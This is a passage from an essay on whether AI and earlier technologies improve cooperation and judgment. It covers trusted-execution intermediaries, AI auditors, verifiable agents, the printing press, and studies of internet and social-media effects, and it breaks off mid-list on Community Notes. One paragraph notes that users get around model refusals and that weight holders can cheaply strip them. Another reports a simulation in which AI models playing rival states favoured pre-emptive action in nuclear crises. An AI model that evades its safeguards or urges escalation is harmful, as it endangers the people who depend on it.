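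**Confidential intermediaries** deal with secrets that lose their value once revealed. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) models an inventor who needs an investor. Say the invention is worth 100 with the investor's backing and 40 without it. If the inventor explains the idea, the investor can take it and pay nothing, so the inventor keeps quiet and gets 40. The paper proposes that each side send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, hardware built so that even its operator can't read what is inside. The inventor's agent explains the idea and the investor's agent offers a price. If they agree, the hardware releases the idea and the payment. Otherwise, it deletes everything. In the model, the two sides split the gain of 60 equally, leaving the inventor with 70 and the investor with 30.

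This is possible because software can be made to forget a secret, which a human mediator cannot do. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, find further uses for provable forgetting. For example, some negotiators hold out for months because giving way once would make them look weak, but they could not build a reputation for toughness if the agents forgot every earlier offer. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes a similar role for AI in problems too complex for present cryptography, provided that the model keeps no memory between uses, strict rules limit what leaves the system, and both sides accept that the model is competent and trustworthy.

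To help prevent the war of 1904, Japan could have shown such an intermediary its war plans, and the intermediary could have told Russia only that the odds were even. One difficulty is security. Schlegel and Sun list several successful attacks on this kind of hardware, and in the model of Stephenson and colleagues a secret is safe only up to a certain value, above which the companies running the hardware would gain more by stealing it than they would risk in penalties. War plans are worth a great deal, and no court could fine a government enough to protect them. Another difficulty is that the answer would itself have revealed something about Japan's strength, and if Russia had believed it, Russia would have sent more troops east. Confidential intermediaries look much more promising for business deals, where secrets are worth less and the answer reveals little.

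**Monitoring** helps with deals that fail because cheating would go unseen, like the limit on pumping from the shared well. In Forethought's proposal, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor reads all of one side's records, asks for anything that seems to be missing, reports its conclusions to both sides and then deletes the data. Forethought considers this technically harder than fast facilitation, partly because a determined cheat could give the auditor forged records.

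Cheating must also be punished once it is detected. Forethought proposes cheap AI arbitration that could pay penalties automatically from money the parties had deposited. If this fails, companies can turn to the courts, but states have no comparable authority above them. Monitoring deters cheating only while the victim can still retaliate, so it would not protect state B once state A had become dominant.

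**AI agents with verifiable conduct** are the most direct answer to the commitment problem, because an agent's code would itself be its promise. Schlegel and Sun trace the idea to work by Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, in which programs read each other's code before they interact. The simplest example is a program that cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. If two parties submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a selfish one instead, because the other party's program would detect the difference and refuse to cooperate.

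This fails if the parties cannot fully inspect the code, or if someone changes it afterwards. Both are serious problems with today's AI models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no one can read as instructions. An agent can also bind only the decisions its owner has really handed over, so its commitment to military restraint would not bind a president who can switch it off and call the generals.

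### Who agrees, and at whose expense

The newsletter writer Poleg thinks that the scarce resource is consent, and never was intelligence. If every car drove itself perfectly, each would still take the side street that saves its passenger three minutes and slows down a neighbourhood. A system that directed all the cars could fix the traffic, but only by making some people arrive later than they could have. As a partial answer, Dafoe and colleagues suggest using AI to design congestion charges or navigation apps that every driver would have reason to accept. If the total gain is large enough, the winners can compensate the losers. But somebody first has to approve the scheme and decide whose journey matters most.

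A more serious objection is that the same tools would help people who cooperate against everyone else. Members of a cartel cannot sue each other for breaking a price agreement. Coup plotters cannot safely write anything down, and any officer they approach may report them. Tools that replace courts and personal trust are most useful to groups like these, which can rely on neither. Forethought accepts that confidential tools could serve price-fixers, crime rings and coup plotters, and could let AI companies collude against the rest of society. Dafoe and colleagues add that pricing algorithms may raise the risk of collusion even if the firms never communicate, and that anything that makes promises believable can do the same for threats.

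80,000 Hours replies that most people mean well, which is little comfort about cartels, whose members only want higher profits.

Dafoe and colleagues offer a better reply, the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually do good overall. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides make them. Easier coordination might even help a cartel's customers more than the cartel, because a million customers currently find it much harder to organize than five firms do.

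But this depends on the gains being widely shared. Forethought expects governments and the public to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses do, and warns that high running costs could favour the wealthy. It argues that someone will build the tools anyway, so careful people should get involved early and favour versions that are hard to abuse, such as open facilitation of public meetings. That seems sensible for facilitation, but confidential tools are much harder to protect from abuse, because the secrecy that would let rival states check each other's weapons would also hide a conspiracy.

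AI could also leave each group peaceful internally but more hostile to the others. Dafoe and colleagues recognise that greater unity in one country can endanger its rivals. They are encouraged by the long run of history, in which tribes gave way to cities, cities to states and states to a world economy. They also think that competition between groups drove much of this progress. That competition included many wars. A trend over thousands of years is weak evidence about whether the next ten will be peaceful.

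### When AI itself shifts the balance of power

Many people expect advanced AI to cause the large, rapid shifts in power that Powell describes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country which alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no one could resist it any longer. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are more doubtful that such an advantage is possible. But they point out that rivals might attack merely because they feared it, and ask how the United States could convince them that it would not use such power to threaten their survival.

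Most of the usual ways of showing good faith fail here. If the United States made a large sacrifice to reassure its rivals, they would learn little from it, because an aggressive United States would make the same sacrifice. It would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a war until it was dominant. Public promises work because countries fear a bad reputation, but a country that no longer needed any others might not have that fear.

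Patell and Guest consider stronger measures. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so that it would lose them if it broke its word. But this would deter it only if the chips were worth more to it than world domination, and a dominant state might simply take them back. Developers could also train their models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But users still find ways around such refusals, and anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove the refusals. A rival would also have to be sure that there was no secret model without them.

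They are more hopeful about a case they consider realistic, in which rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would abuse it. If a rival put each of these at 50%, assuming the ones before it, it would see a one in eight chance of the United States gaining such an advantage and abusing it. Modest reassurance might then be enough to make war look like the worse option.

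*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives other reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Destroying a rival's programme might not be feasible, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. Policymakers are also likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though a trusted forecaster of the kind Shulman hopes for could remove this obstacle to war by persuading them to take it seriously. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also favours more openness about AI capabilities, but warns that a country that learned more about a rival's progress might become more alarmed.

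AI advisers would not necessarily calm a frightened government either. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulated nuclear crises in which leading AI models played the opposing states. In every game between a rising and a declining power, the models' reasoning favored acting before the balance shifted. The scenario itself stated that the opportunity might not come again, which weakens this evidence, but the models did not reject the suggestion.

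Fearon mentions one remedy that needs no new technology. A rising state can give away part of its new strength, which may save it from attack. Older European diplomacy had a similar practice, called compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. A country that led in AI could likewise share its systems or slow down until others caught up. Sharing would make the others less afraid of domination, but it would also spread dangerous capabilities.

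## The printing press: growth, religious war and slow gains in knowledge

Printing is the only one of the four precedents old enough for historians to follow its effects over several centuries. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 the real price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Merchants profited within decades, persecution and religious war came next, and the institutions of modern science took about two centuries to develop.

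| Date | Years after 1450 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1478 | 28 | The first known printed mathematics textbook teaches arithmetic to future merchants |
| 1487 | 37 | Heinrich Kramer publishes a handbook for witch-hunters |
| 1500 | 50 | At least 205 European cities have had a press |
| 1517 | 67 | Martin Luther's Ninety-five Theses start the Reformation |
| 1543 | 93 | Copernicus publishes on the heavens and Vesalius on human anatomy |
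| 1559 | 109 | The Pope issues the first Roman Index of forbidden books |
| 1562 | 112 | Religious wars begin in France |
| 1618–48 | 168–198 | The Thirty Years' War depopulates much of Germany |
| 1660–66 | 210–216 | Scholars found the Royal Society in London and the Academy of Sciences in Paris |

### Did print make science possible?

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The unacknowledged revolution*, the opening chapter of *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), that the move from the copyist's desk to the printer's workshop "revolutionized all forms of learning". Her main reason was that print fixed texts, so scholars could correct them and build on them.

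Suppose each copyist adds five mistakes to a table of star positions and corrects none. After ten rounds, a manuscript contains about fifty mistakes, and a manuscript copied along a different route contains a different fifty. A printer who makes fifty mistakes repeats them in every copy, but readers in Kraków and Oxford can then discuss the same page, report the errors to the printer and buy a better second edition. They can also compare rival books. In 1563 the sixteen-year-old Tycho Brahe checked two sets of planetary tables against the sky and found one wrong by about a month and the other by days. He spent much of his life making better observations.

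Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early print was much less reliable than this. One of his examples, repeated in the Austin Chronicle's review, is Shakespeare's First Folio of 1623, which had irregular spelling, wrongly numbered pages and so many corrections made during printing that no two copies were alike. Printers also pirated and abridged books without asking the author. In Johns's account, people made print trustworthy through bodies such as the Stationers' Company, the guild that policed the London book trade, and the Royal Society, whose members read one another's work before the Society vouched for it. He later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Johns on Piracy* (2012), that the Society's experimenters "created the distant origins of peer review, journals, and archives".

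Even these institutions were shaky at first. Isaac Newton caused a crisis in the 1670s by refusing to follow the Royal Society's system of reading and registering new ideas, according to Times Higher Education. Phipps, in *Printing practice done by the book*, thinks the feud between Newton and the astronomer John Flamsteed best sums up Johns's argument. In 1712 Newton and Edmond Halley published Flamsteed's star catalogue without his consent. Flamsteed later got hold of 300 of the 400 copies and burned them.

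Stallybrass reports that most scholars in the field think Johns finally discredited Eisenstein. Johns seems right that a reader in 1620 could not trust a book just because it was printed. But his evidence counts much less against a weaker version of her thesis, that print made correcting errors easy enough to be worth organising. The Royal Society could hardly have vouched for manuscripts that changed every time someone copied them.

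### More books and bigger cities

The number of books was growing long before Gutenberg. In *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, Buringh and van Zanden (2009) estimated that the output of manuscripts and printed books in Western Europe grew by an average of about 1 per cent a year from the sixth century to the eighteenth. At that rate, output multiplies about 400,000 times in thirteen centuries. They attribute the rise after 1450 to lower prices and probably to higher literacy. *What is an Incunabulum?* puts printers' output at about 20 million volumes in the first fifty years and almost 200 million in the next hundred, though other estimates for the first fifty years are as low as eight million.

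These figures cannot show that printing raised literacy. As Our World in Data explains, Buringh and van Zanden calculated literacy from the number of books people bought, after allowing for lower prices. They assumed that a 1 per cent fall in price raises purchases by 1.4 per cent. If rich families bought more books than this predicts, the method would count the extra books as a rise in literacy.

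Economists looking for an effect of printing on national productivity found none. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared cities instead. By 1500, 205 of the 1,811 cities in his data had adopted the press. Among cities with population records, the early adopters grew 20 percentage points more than the others between 1500 and 1600. The gap was about the same after he controlled for differences such as ports, universities and political capitals.

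Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow quickly, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz to account for this. The alloy for casting type was a trade secret, and most early printers had trained in Mainz or learned from someone who had, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press whatever their prospects. Distance from Mainz predicted city growth in the century after 1500 but not in the century before. Dittmar found no significant effect for distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg. Using distance from Mainz raises the estimated gain to 78 percentage points, but the margin of error is so wide that the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to a tripling of the population.

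Most of the gain went to ports. Away from the sea, cities with a press grew only slightly faster than cities without one, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This fits Dittmar's explanation that printers sold hundreds of arithmetic textbooks and merchants' manuals, which were most useful to people in long-distance trade. By 1800 the early printing cities' lead in raw growth had shrunk to 7 points. The adjusted lead is larger, at about 35 per cent, mainly because printers had settled in large cities, which tended to grow more slowly.

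City growth measures prosperity, so this evidence has the same limit as the comparison with rural electrification. It does suggest that thousands of merchants learned to calculate interest and keep better accounts, which is a real but narrow improvement in judgment.

### From pamphlets to religious war

Luther's writings sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. A typical Reformation pamphlet had about eight pages, cost little, was easy to hide and suited reading aloud to the illiterate. There was no copyright, so printers in one city freely reprinted what had sold in another.

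Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. In a direct comparison that controlled for size, location and local government, they were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 11 points in 1600, with no clear difference in 1530. When he used distance from Mainz, as Dittmar had, the estimated effect was 52 points in 1530, 44 in 1560 and 29 in 1600. In the 2014 published version, the estimate was 29 points or more by 1600.

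Rubin explains the gap between the two methods by noting that the Catholic Church was one of the biggest early customers for print, ordering indulgences, service books and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Presses therefore often went to cities where the Church was strong. These cities were slow to convert, which hid the effect of the press in the direct comparison. His explanation is plausible, but the estimate deserves some caution because it goes from nothing to 52 points when the method changes, and the effect in 1600 disappeared under another statistical method he tried.

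The Reformation's effect on coordination is easier to judge than whether it made cities wiser. Catholic and Protestant forces fought in Germany, France and the Netherlands for much of the next 130 years. Leiden, later a major publishing centre, lost a third of its people around the time of a Spanish siege in the 1570s. Dittmar argues that economists cannot treat these wars as unrelated to printing, because print had helped to spread the Reformation. He thinks the fighting may have cancelled some of printing's economic gains.

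Printing was one of several causes. Princes and city councils wanted the Church's property, and the Ottoman advance forced the Emperor to make concessions to the reformers. No one has measured how much the Reformation contributed to war as carefully as Rubin measured how much the press contributed to the Reformation.

Print also did nothing to solve commitment problems. In 1598 the French king promised Protestants toleration and let them hold fortified towns as security. The crown took away their military strongholds in the 1620s and revoked the toleration in 1685. The terms of the promise were public, but by then nobody in France could enforce them.

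### The witch-hunter's handbook

In 1487 the friar Heinrich Kramer published *Malleus maleficarum*, a practical guide to finding, questioning and convicting witches. People had long believed in witches, but for most of the Middle Ages the authorities seldom prosecuted them. Kramer described witches as an organised conspiracy with the devil, and urged secular judges to use torture and accept hearsay. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000.

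Printers issued 28 editions of the book. Data on 553 cities in Central Europe show that a city was more likely to hold its first witch trial if several editions had appeared in the previous ten years. Going from one recent edition to nearly three raised the odds by about 30 per cent, after allowing for religious battles, unusual weather and forms of local government. A city was also more likely to start holding trials if its neighbours had held them, or if it traded with well-connected cities.

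The link between the book and the trials is modest, and it could partly reflect other changes over the same period, because the number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year. Cities near where the book was printed were no more likely to hold trials than distant ones, though one would expect them to have seen it first. But local demand for persecution does not explain where the book was printed, since only five of the nine cities that printed it held trials. There is also direct evidence that officials used it. Nuremberg's city council consulted it in 1489, and the authorities in Trier relied on it openly in the 1580s.

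The people who acted on Kramer's book were educated. It looked like the best expert advice available because it seemed to have the approval of a university's theologians, a pope and an emperor. Magistrates who used it tortured suspects until they confessed, and each confession seemed to prove the book right. By contrast, a merchant who used a bad arithmetic book found out when he lost money. Printing improved judgment fastest where mistakes were easy to notice, which is an older form of the feedback problem.

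Print also eventually spread the case against the witch trials. The physician Johann Weyer attacked them in a book of 1563, and in 1631 the Jesuit Friedrich Spee argued that torture would make anyone confess. But some of the worst persecutions, at Würzburg and Bamberg, took place in the 1620s, about sixty years after Weyer's book.

### What censorship cost Italy

Italy had 56 of the 205 early printing cities, more than any other country, and in the early sixteenth century its scholars published more than most others in Europe, but they later fell far behind. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, counted works in modern library catalogues, including later editions, by members of universities and academies. For the period 1470–1539, the median published scholar had 93 publications in Italy and 77 in Britain and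 Ireland. For 1680–1749, the median had fallen to 27 in Italy and risen to 137 in Britain and Ireland.

To estimate how much of the decline the Church's ban on certain books caused, Blasutto and de la Croix modelled authors who draw on earlier books and then choose between safe and forbidden kinds of work. In the model, suppressing 18 per cent of non-conformist books reduces the share of non-conformist authors from 52 to 29 per cent. About half of the damage comes from talented people moving to safe subjects, and the rest from the loss of the books themselves. Without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher, an effect almost four times as large as that of Italy's economic troubles. This does not mean 43 per cent more publications, and the estimate depends on the model correctly predicting what would have happened in an uncensored Italy.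 The CAGE Research Centre (2022) adds that censorship encouraged creative people to move to places that resisted it, so other countries gained some of the talent Italy lost.

### Print or institutions?

In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr gives much of the credit for the later gains to the Republic of Letters, a network of scholars who wrote to each other across Europe, criticised each other's work and competed for reputation. Europe had many rulers, so no one ruler could silence the network. Galileo, for example, was under house arrest near Florence when he published his last great book in Leiden in 1638.

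As Dittmar notes, Mokyr ranks print among the inventions that did most to make existing knowledge easy to access, but argues that its effect on whole economies was small. The correspondence and the press also depended on each other. Henry Oldenburg, the Royal Society's secretary, received letters about new experiments from across Europe, and in 1665 he began to print the news in a journal, *Philosophical Transactions*. The Society also recorded when it received each discovery, which gave scholars a reason to reveal their ideas instead of hiding them from rivals, much as a confidential intermediary might do for an inventor today.

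Print without such institutions did not reliably produce science. East Asia had printing for centuries before Gutenberg, and Italian scholarship declined even though Italy kept its presses. But medieval Europe also had universities and learned correspondence for some three centuries before 1450 without a scientific revolution. These comparisons are crude, since the societies differed in many other ways, but they suggest that print was nearly necessary, though far from sufficient, and that institutions largely determined whether cheap books spread knowledge or error. Print and institutions each made the other more productive, so the credit cannot sensibly be divided between them.

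### Printing on the four tests

Printing clearly improved assisted performance, at least when the book was good. Some merchants' manuals contained tables of interest and tariffs, which let traders look up answers they could not easily have calculated. Printing probably improved retained ability too. The arithmetic textbooks made students work through problems, and students who had done so could still calculate after closing the book. But this is an inference from what the books contained, since nobody tested sixteenth-century merchants without their manuals.

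Print changed institutions' decisions, for better and for worse. Trading houses adopted double-entry bookkeeping from printed guides, and courts adopted Kramer's methods of interrogation. A tool can therefore fail the third test even when institutions adopt and follow it.

Printing does well on the fourth test in one respect, because it lastingly improved what societies know and how they check it. *Philosophical Transactions* still appears, and scientists still publish, criticise and correct much as its founders intended. Whether ordinary people became better calibrated is unknown. Evidence of better moral conduct is even harder to find, because persecutors and their critics both used the press, and the persecutors began using it much earlier.

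### Two centuries, and whether AI could shorten them

The Royal Society came 210 years after Gutenberg's press. 80,000 Hours imagines a century of progress in a decade. At that pace, 210 years would shrink to 21, and the equivalent of the Royal Society would appear in late 2043, counting from the arrival of chatbots at the end of 2022. A plan that depends on the benefit arriving within five years would require progress about forty times as fast as it was with print.

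Choosing 1660 makes the delay look longer than some other dates would. Merchants gained within decades, and Copernicus and Vesalius published within a century. If the later gains had little to do with print, the delay is also weak evidence of how long a new medium takes to help. But the long delay is more relevant to the plans for AI, because they depend on decisions about war, regulation and dangerous technology, where mistakes are more like the magistrate's than the merchant's.

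There are good reasons to expect AI to move faster than the printing press did. Printers had to carry a secret craft from city to city on foot or by cart, and most Europeans could not read what they printed, whereas a new AI model can reach users around the world on the day of its release. Early modern scholars also had to invent peer review and scientific journals, which we already have. Most important, AI might help to check its own output and everyone else's, which a press could not do. Shulman, for example, proposes a watchdog that reviews a billion claims.

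The first of these advantages would remove only a small part of the delay. By 1500 books were already cheap and presses were common, but the Royal Society was not founded until 160 years later. Europeans needed that long to find ways of deciding whose books to believe, while rulers banned books and rival churches were at war. The internet has since spread knowledge and rumour far faster than print did, but agreement about whom to trust has not sped up by a comparable amount.

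AI can check claims, which the printing press could not, so it could directly speed up the slow gains in knowledge. But this would help only if people on opposing sides trusted the checker, and a sixteenth-century Catholic would not have trusted one built in Lutheran Wittenberg. Faster change could also make the harms arrive sooner. Kramer's witch-hunting handbook appeared 37 years after Gutenberg's press. If change were ten times faster, its equivalent would appear in under four years.

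## The internet: more information, mixed effects on knowledge and trust

In the 1990s, enthusiasts expected the internet to improve what people knew and how they behaved. The best-known statement of this hope is John Perry Barlow's *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996). Barlow, a songwriter who campaigned against government control of the internet, promised "a civilization of the Mind" and hoped it would be "more humane and fair than the world your governments have made before". He was protesting against a new American law that, according to his email announcing the declaration, threatened people with a $250,000 fine for swearing online.

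Researchers have thousands of times more data on the internet than historians have on the press. They can also run experiments, which historians of the press cannot. The evidence suggests that the internet gave people more information, made them more active in politics, and reduced their trust in government. It may also have made them dislike their political opponents slightly more.

### Counting the studies

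*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) collected 496 articles and sorted 354 reported links between digital media and politics by whether they were good or bad for democracy. Heavier users of digital media took part in politics more and, in most studies, knew more about it. They also trusted institutions less, and most studies linked digital media to more polarisation, populism and hatred. Only 24 articles could separate cause from correlation, but these showed much the same pattern.

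The good effects appeared mostly in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and the bad ones mostly in Europe and the United States. Some effects are hard to classify. Losing trust in the government, for example, may weaken a democracy but may also be the first step towards replacing a dictatorship.

The review counts only the direction of each link, so a tiny effect weighs as much as a large one. The benefits also look less secure in studies with open data. For outcomes such as participation and knowledge, 58 per cent of the links in those studies were beneficial (19 against 14), compared with 76 per cent in studies without open data (103 against 33). Part of this gap may come from surveys of participation, which seldom share their data. A later team repeated the review with studies up to March 2024 and confirmed the pattern, according to the Max Planck Institute for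 Human Development's *The evidence is piling up*. But the repeat used the same method and so has the same weaknesses, and Oswald, who co-led the original review, still names "What causes what?" as the most urgent question.

One mechanism in the review would also apply to AI. Some social media users stop looking for news because they expect important news to reach them anyway. This is cognitive offloading, since they rely on the feed to select what they need to know. One study found that this belief lowered their political knowledge, though less so among people who also used other news sources.

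### Less trust, for good reasons

Whether the decline in trust is harmful depends partly on whether the governments deserved to be trusted. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) studied the arrival of 3G, the first mobile networks on which people could browse the web freely and watch videos. It combined coverage maps with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. In an average region, 39 per cent of the population gained access over the decade. As a result, confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points from an average of 51 per cent, and the share of people who thought the government was corrupt rose by 1.4 points from 77 per cent.

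Phone companies might have built networks first in places where people were already losing confidence in government, so Guriev and colleagues also used differences in how often lightning strikes. Power surges from lightning make mobile networks more expensive to run, so stormy regions got 3G later for reasons unrelated to politics. This method gave the same result. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change when 3G arrived.

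The effect of 3G on confidence in government depended on what there was to find out. Confidence fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell further where the government controlled newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of the government. When journalists published the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, people in regions with 3G were more likely to conclude that their own officials were corrupt. Beliefs moved towards the facts, so this is some of the best evidence that easier access to information has improved judgment on a large scale.

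A Chinese survey from 2021 fits this account less well. *The impact of internet use in the digital era* reports that people who do not use the internet trust politics more than those who do, even though China censors the internet heavily. This is only a correlation, and people who stay offline in China probably differ from internet users in age, schooling and where they live.

It is less clear that better-informed voters made better choices. In 102 European elections, the spread of 3G reduced the governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Guriev and colleagues could not test why. Voters can learn that a government is corrupt without learning who would govern better, and mobile internet also spread false stories, as in the mass WhatsApp messages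 of Jair Bolsonaro's 2018 campaign in Brazil.

### Old people polarised fastest

As the internet spread, Americans' dislike of the other party grew faster among older people, who used social media less, even though many people blamed the internet for it. *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) tests whether polarisation rose most among the heaviest internet users. It combines nine measures of polarisation, such as how coldly people feel towards the other party and how often they vote for a single party throughout the ballot. Between 1996 and 2012 the combined index rose by 0.38 among people aged 75 and over, and by 0.05 among adults under 40. In 2012 about 80 per cent of the younger group used social media, against fewer than 20 per cent of the older one. Adding the 2016 election did not change the pattern. Brown University's *Web use does not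 account for the rapid growth in political polarization* (2017) reports that partisan dislike grew three times as fast among people over 65 as among those aged 18 to 39.

This rules out the simplest explanation, but the internet could still have polarised old people indirectly. If young people online pushed politicians and television channels to the extremes, old people would have seen the results on the news. Boxell and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply in a brief for the Cato Institute that the internet could be the main cause only if these indirect effects were quite large compared with the direct effect.

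Their finding is compatible with the causal studies in the review, most of which found that the internet increased polarisation. The internet could make its users somewhat more hostile while something else makes the whole country much more hostile.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

To test the effects of social media directly, researchers paid some of a group of 2,897 Facebook users to stop using it before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left became less polarised in their opinions on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations, a change that would move an average person past about 4 per cent of the population.

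Two years later, Meta worked with academics on a far larger version. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users for *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024). They paid a randomly chosen 27 per cent $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election. The others received $25 to stay off for one week, so the comparison covers five weeks.

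People who left Facebook became worse at telling real recent events from invented ones. The drop was 0.098 standard deviations, a little under a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. They may also have become slightly better at rejecting false stories, such as the claim that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast, but this effect was too small to pass the test the researchers had set in advance. Facebook apparently supplied both news and falsehoods. Leaving it had no clear effect on hostility between the parties, opinions on issues, trust in the election or turnout.

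The two experiments gave conflicting results for opinions on issues, since the 2020 one rules out a change larger than 0.04 in either direction. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may hear about a presidential election through so many other channels that leaving one makes little difference. They also asked about different issues in 2020.

Neither experiment can measure Facebook's effect on the country as a whole. The people who left still lived among friends who used it, watched television channels that competed with it and voted for politicians who campaigned on it. If Facebook had made those friends, channels and politicians more hostile, this would have affected the people who left and the people who stayed equally, so comparing the two groups would not detect it. Five weeks is also short compared with the decade or more that many participants had already spent on the site. Meta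 invited 10.6 million people to get its 19,857 Facebook participants, and the sample excludes anyone who would not give up Facebook for $150.

### Changing what the feed shows

Other experiments left people on the platforms but changed the feed, the stream of posts that a site chooses for each user. In 2020, Meta's academic partners replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the sites, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists similar results for two other changes. Reshared posts spread political news without detectably altering beliefs, and posts from like-minded sources were common but not polarising.

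*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust such findings. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. X did not take part. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose from 33 to 41 per cent. Among people who already had the algorithm, switching it off did not shift these opinions.

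Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people then followed those activists. Posts from those accounts still appeared in their chronological feed after they switched the algorithm off. An experiment that only removes the algorithm would therefore miss this effect, as the Meta study may have done. But the two groups differed from the start. Only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, and people who switch away from the default may react differently from those who keep it.

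The algorithm changed opinions without making the parties dislike each other more. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether a feed could affect that dislike by changing how much hostile content people saw. They wrote a browser extension that used an AI language model to find posts on X expressing hostility, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. For one week before the 2024 election, it moved these posts far down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. Compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The reduction was drastic, at 91 per cent of the exposure, and they measured the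 result only a day after the experiment ended.

A longer trial lasted six months around the same election and changed people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. Of the five alternative rankings Stafford describes in *Another algorithm is possible*, one added news from varied and factual sources, another replaced political posts with ones that would surprise people with stereotypes about the parties, and two favoured posts that both sides liked.

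| Experiment | Participants | Change | Effect on hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook | 19,857 | Five more weeks away | Down 0.031 standard deviations, not significant |
| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram | 15,585 | Five more weeks away | Down 0.030, not significant |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | Algorithm on or off for seven weeks | None detected |
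| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | Hostile posts moved down or up for a week | About 2 degrees out of 100, in the expected direction |
| Six-month trial | 9,386 | Five alternative rankings | Down 0.03, significant |

The results of these experiments are more alike than their headlines suggest. Leaving Facebook for five weeks and using a better feed for six months both reduced hostility by about 0.03 standard deviations, but researchers reported the first as no effect and the second as a success. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*, which followed the same people over time, linked using Twitter to a rise in hostility of 0.03. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that American hostility between the parties has grown by 0.021 a year since 1978, so a reduction of 0.03 would undo less than eighteen months of growth. The effect would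 matter if it accumulated year after year, but no experiment has lasted long enough to test whether it does.

### Where strangers cooperated

Experiments on social media feeds leave out the internet's best results, such as Wikipedia, where volunteers have written more than seven million articles in English alone since 2001. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to check 42 pairs of science articles, and they found about four mistakes per article in Wikipedia and three in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Britannica disputed the comparison.

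Political disagreement may have improved Wikipedia. Political bloggers mostly link to blogs on their own side, but *Jointly They Edit* (2013) found that Wikipedia editors who declare a party had no strong preference for interacting with members of the same party. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) found that articles with a balanced mix of left-wing and right-wing editors tended to be better than those written by one side. Wikipedia's rules make these disagreements useful because editors are supposed to write only what published sources have reported. Two editors who disagree about whether a law is good can still agree on what a newspaper reported about it.

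Open-source software, which anyone may use, copy and change, is an even larger achievement. Linux began as a student's project in 1991 and now runs most web servers. Its licence removes a commitment problem, because contributors who fall out with the project's leaders can take the code and carry on without them. Free-riding does less harm than with a shared well, because extra users don't use up the code. But somebody still has to do the dull work of maintaining it. When a serious flaw called Heartbleed was discovered in 2014, the encryption software that contained it protected a large part of the web but had only one full-time developer.

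People have also used the internet to coordinate harm. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues describe research from Russia in which social media increased violence against foreigners and minorities, but only in places where nationalism was already strong. The effect was greatest for attacks by several people, which suggests that the attackers used social media to find each other.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

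Wikipedia's editors settle disputes by discussion. Community Notes, which Twitter launched in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, does it by calculation. Volunteers write short corrections to posts on X, and other volunteers rate them. A simple majority vote would let the larger political side win every time, so the system looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Birdwatch*:

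1. Each volunteer rates a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
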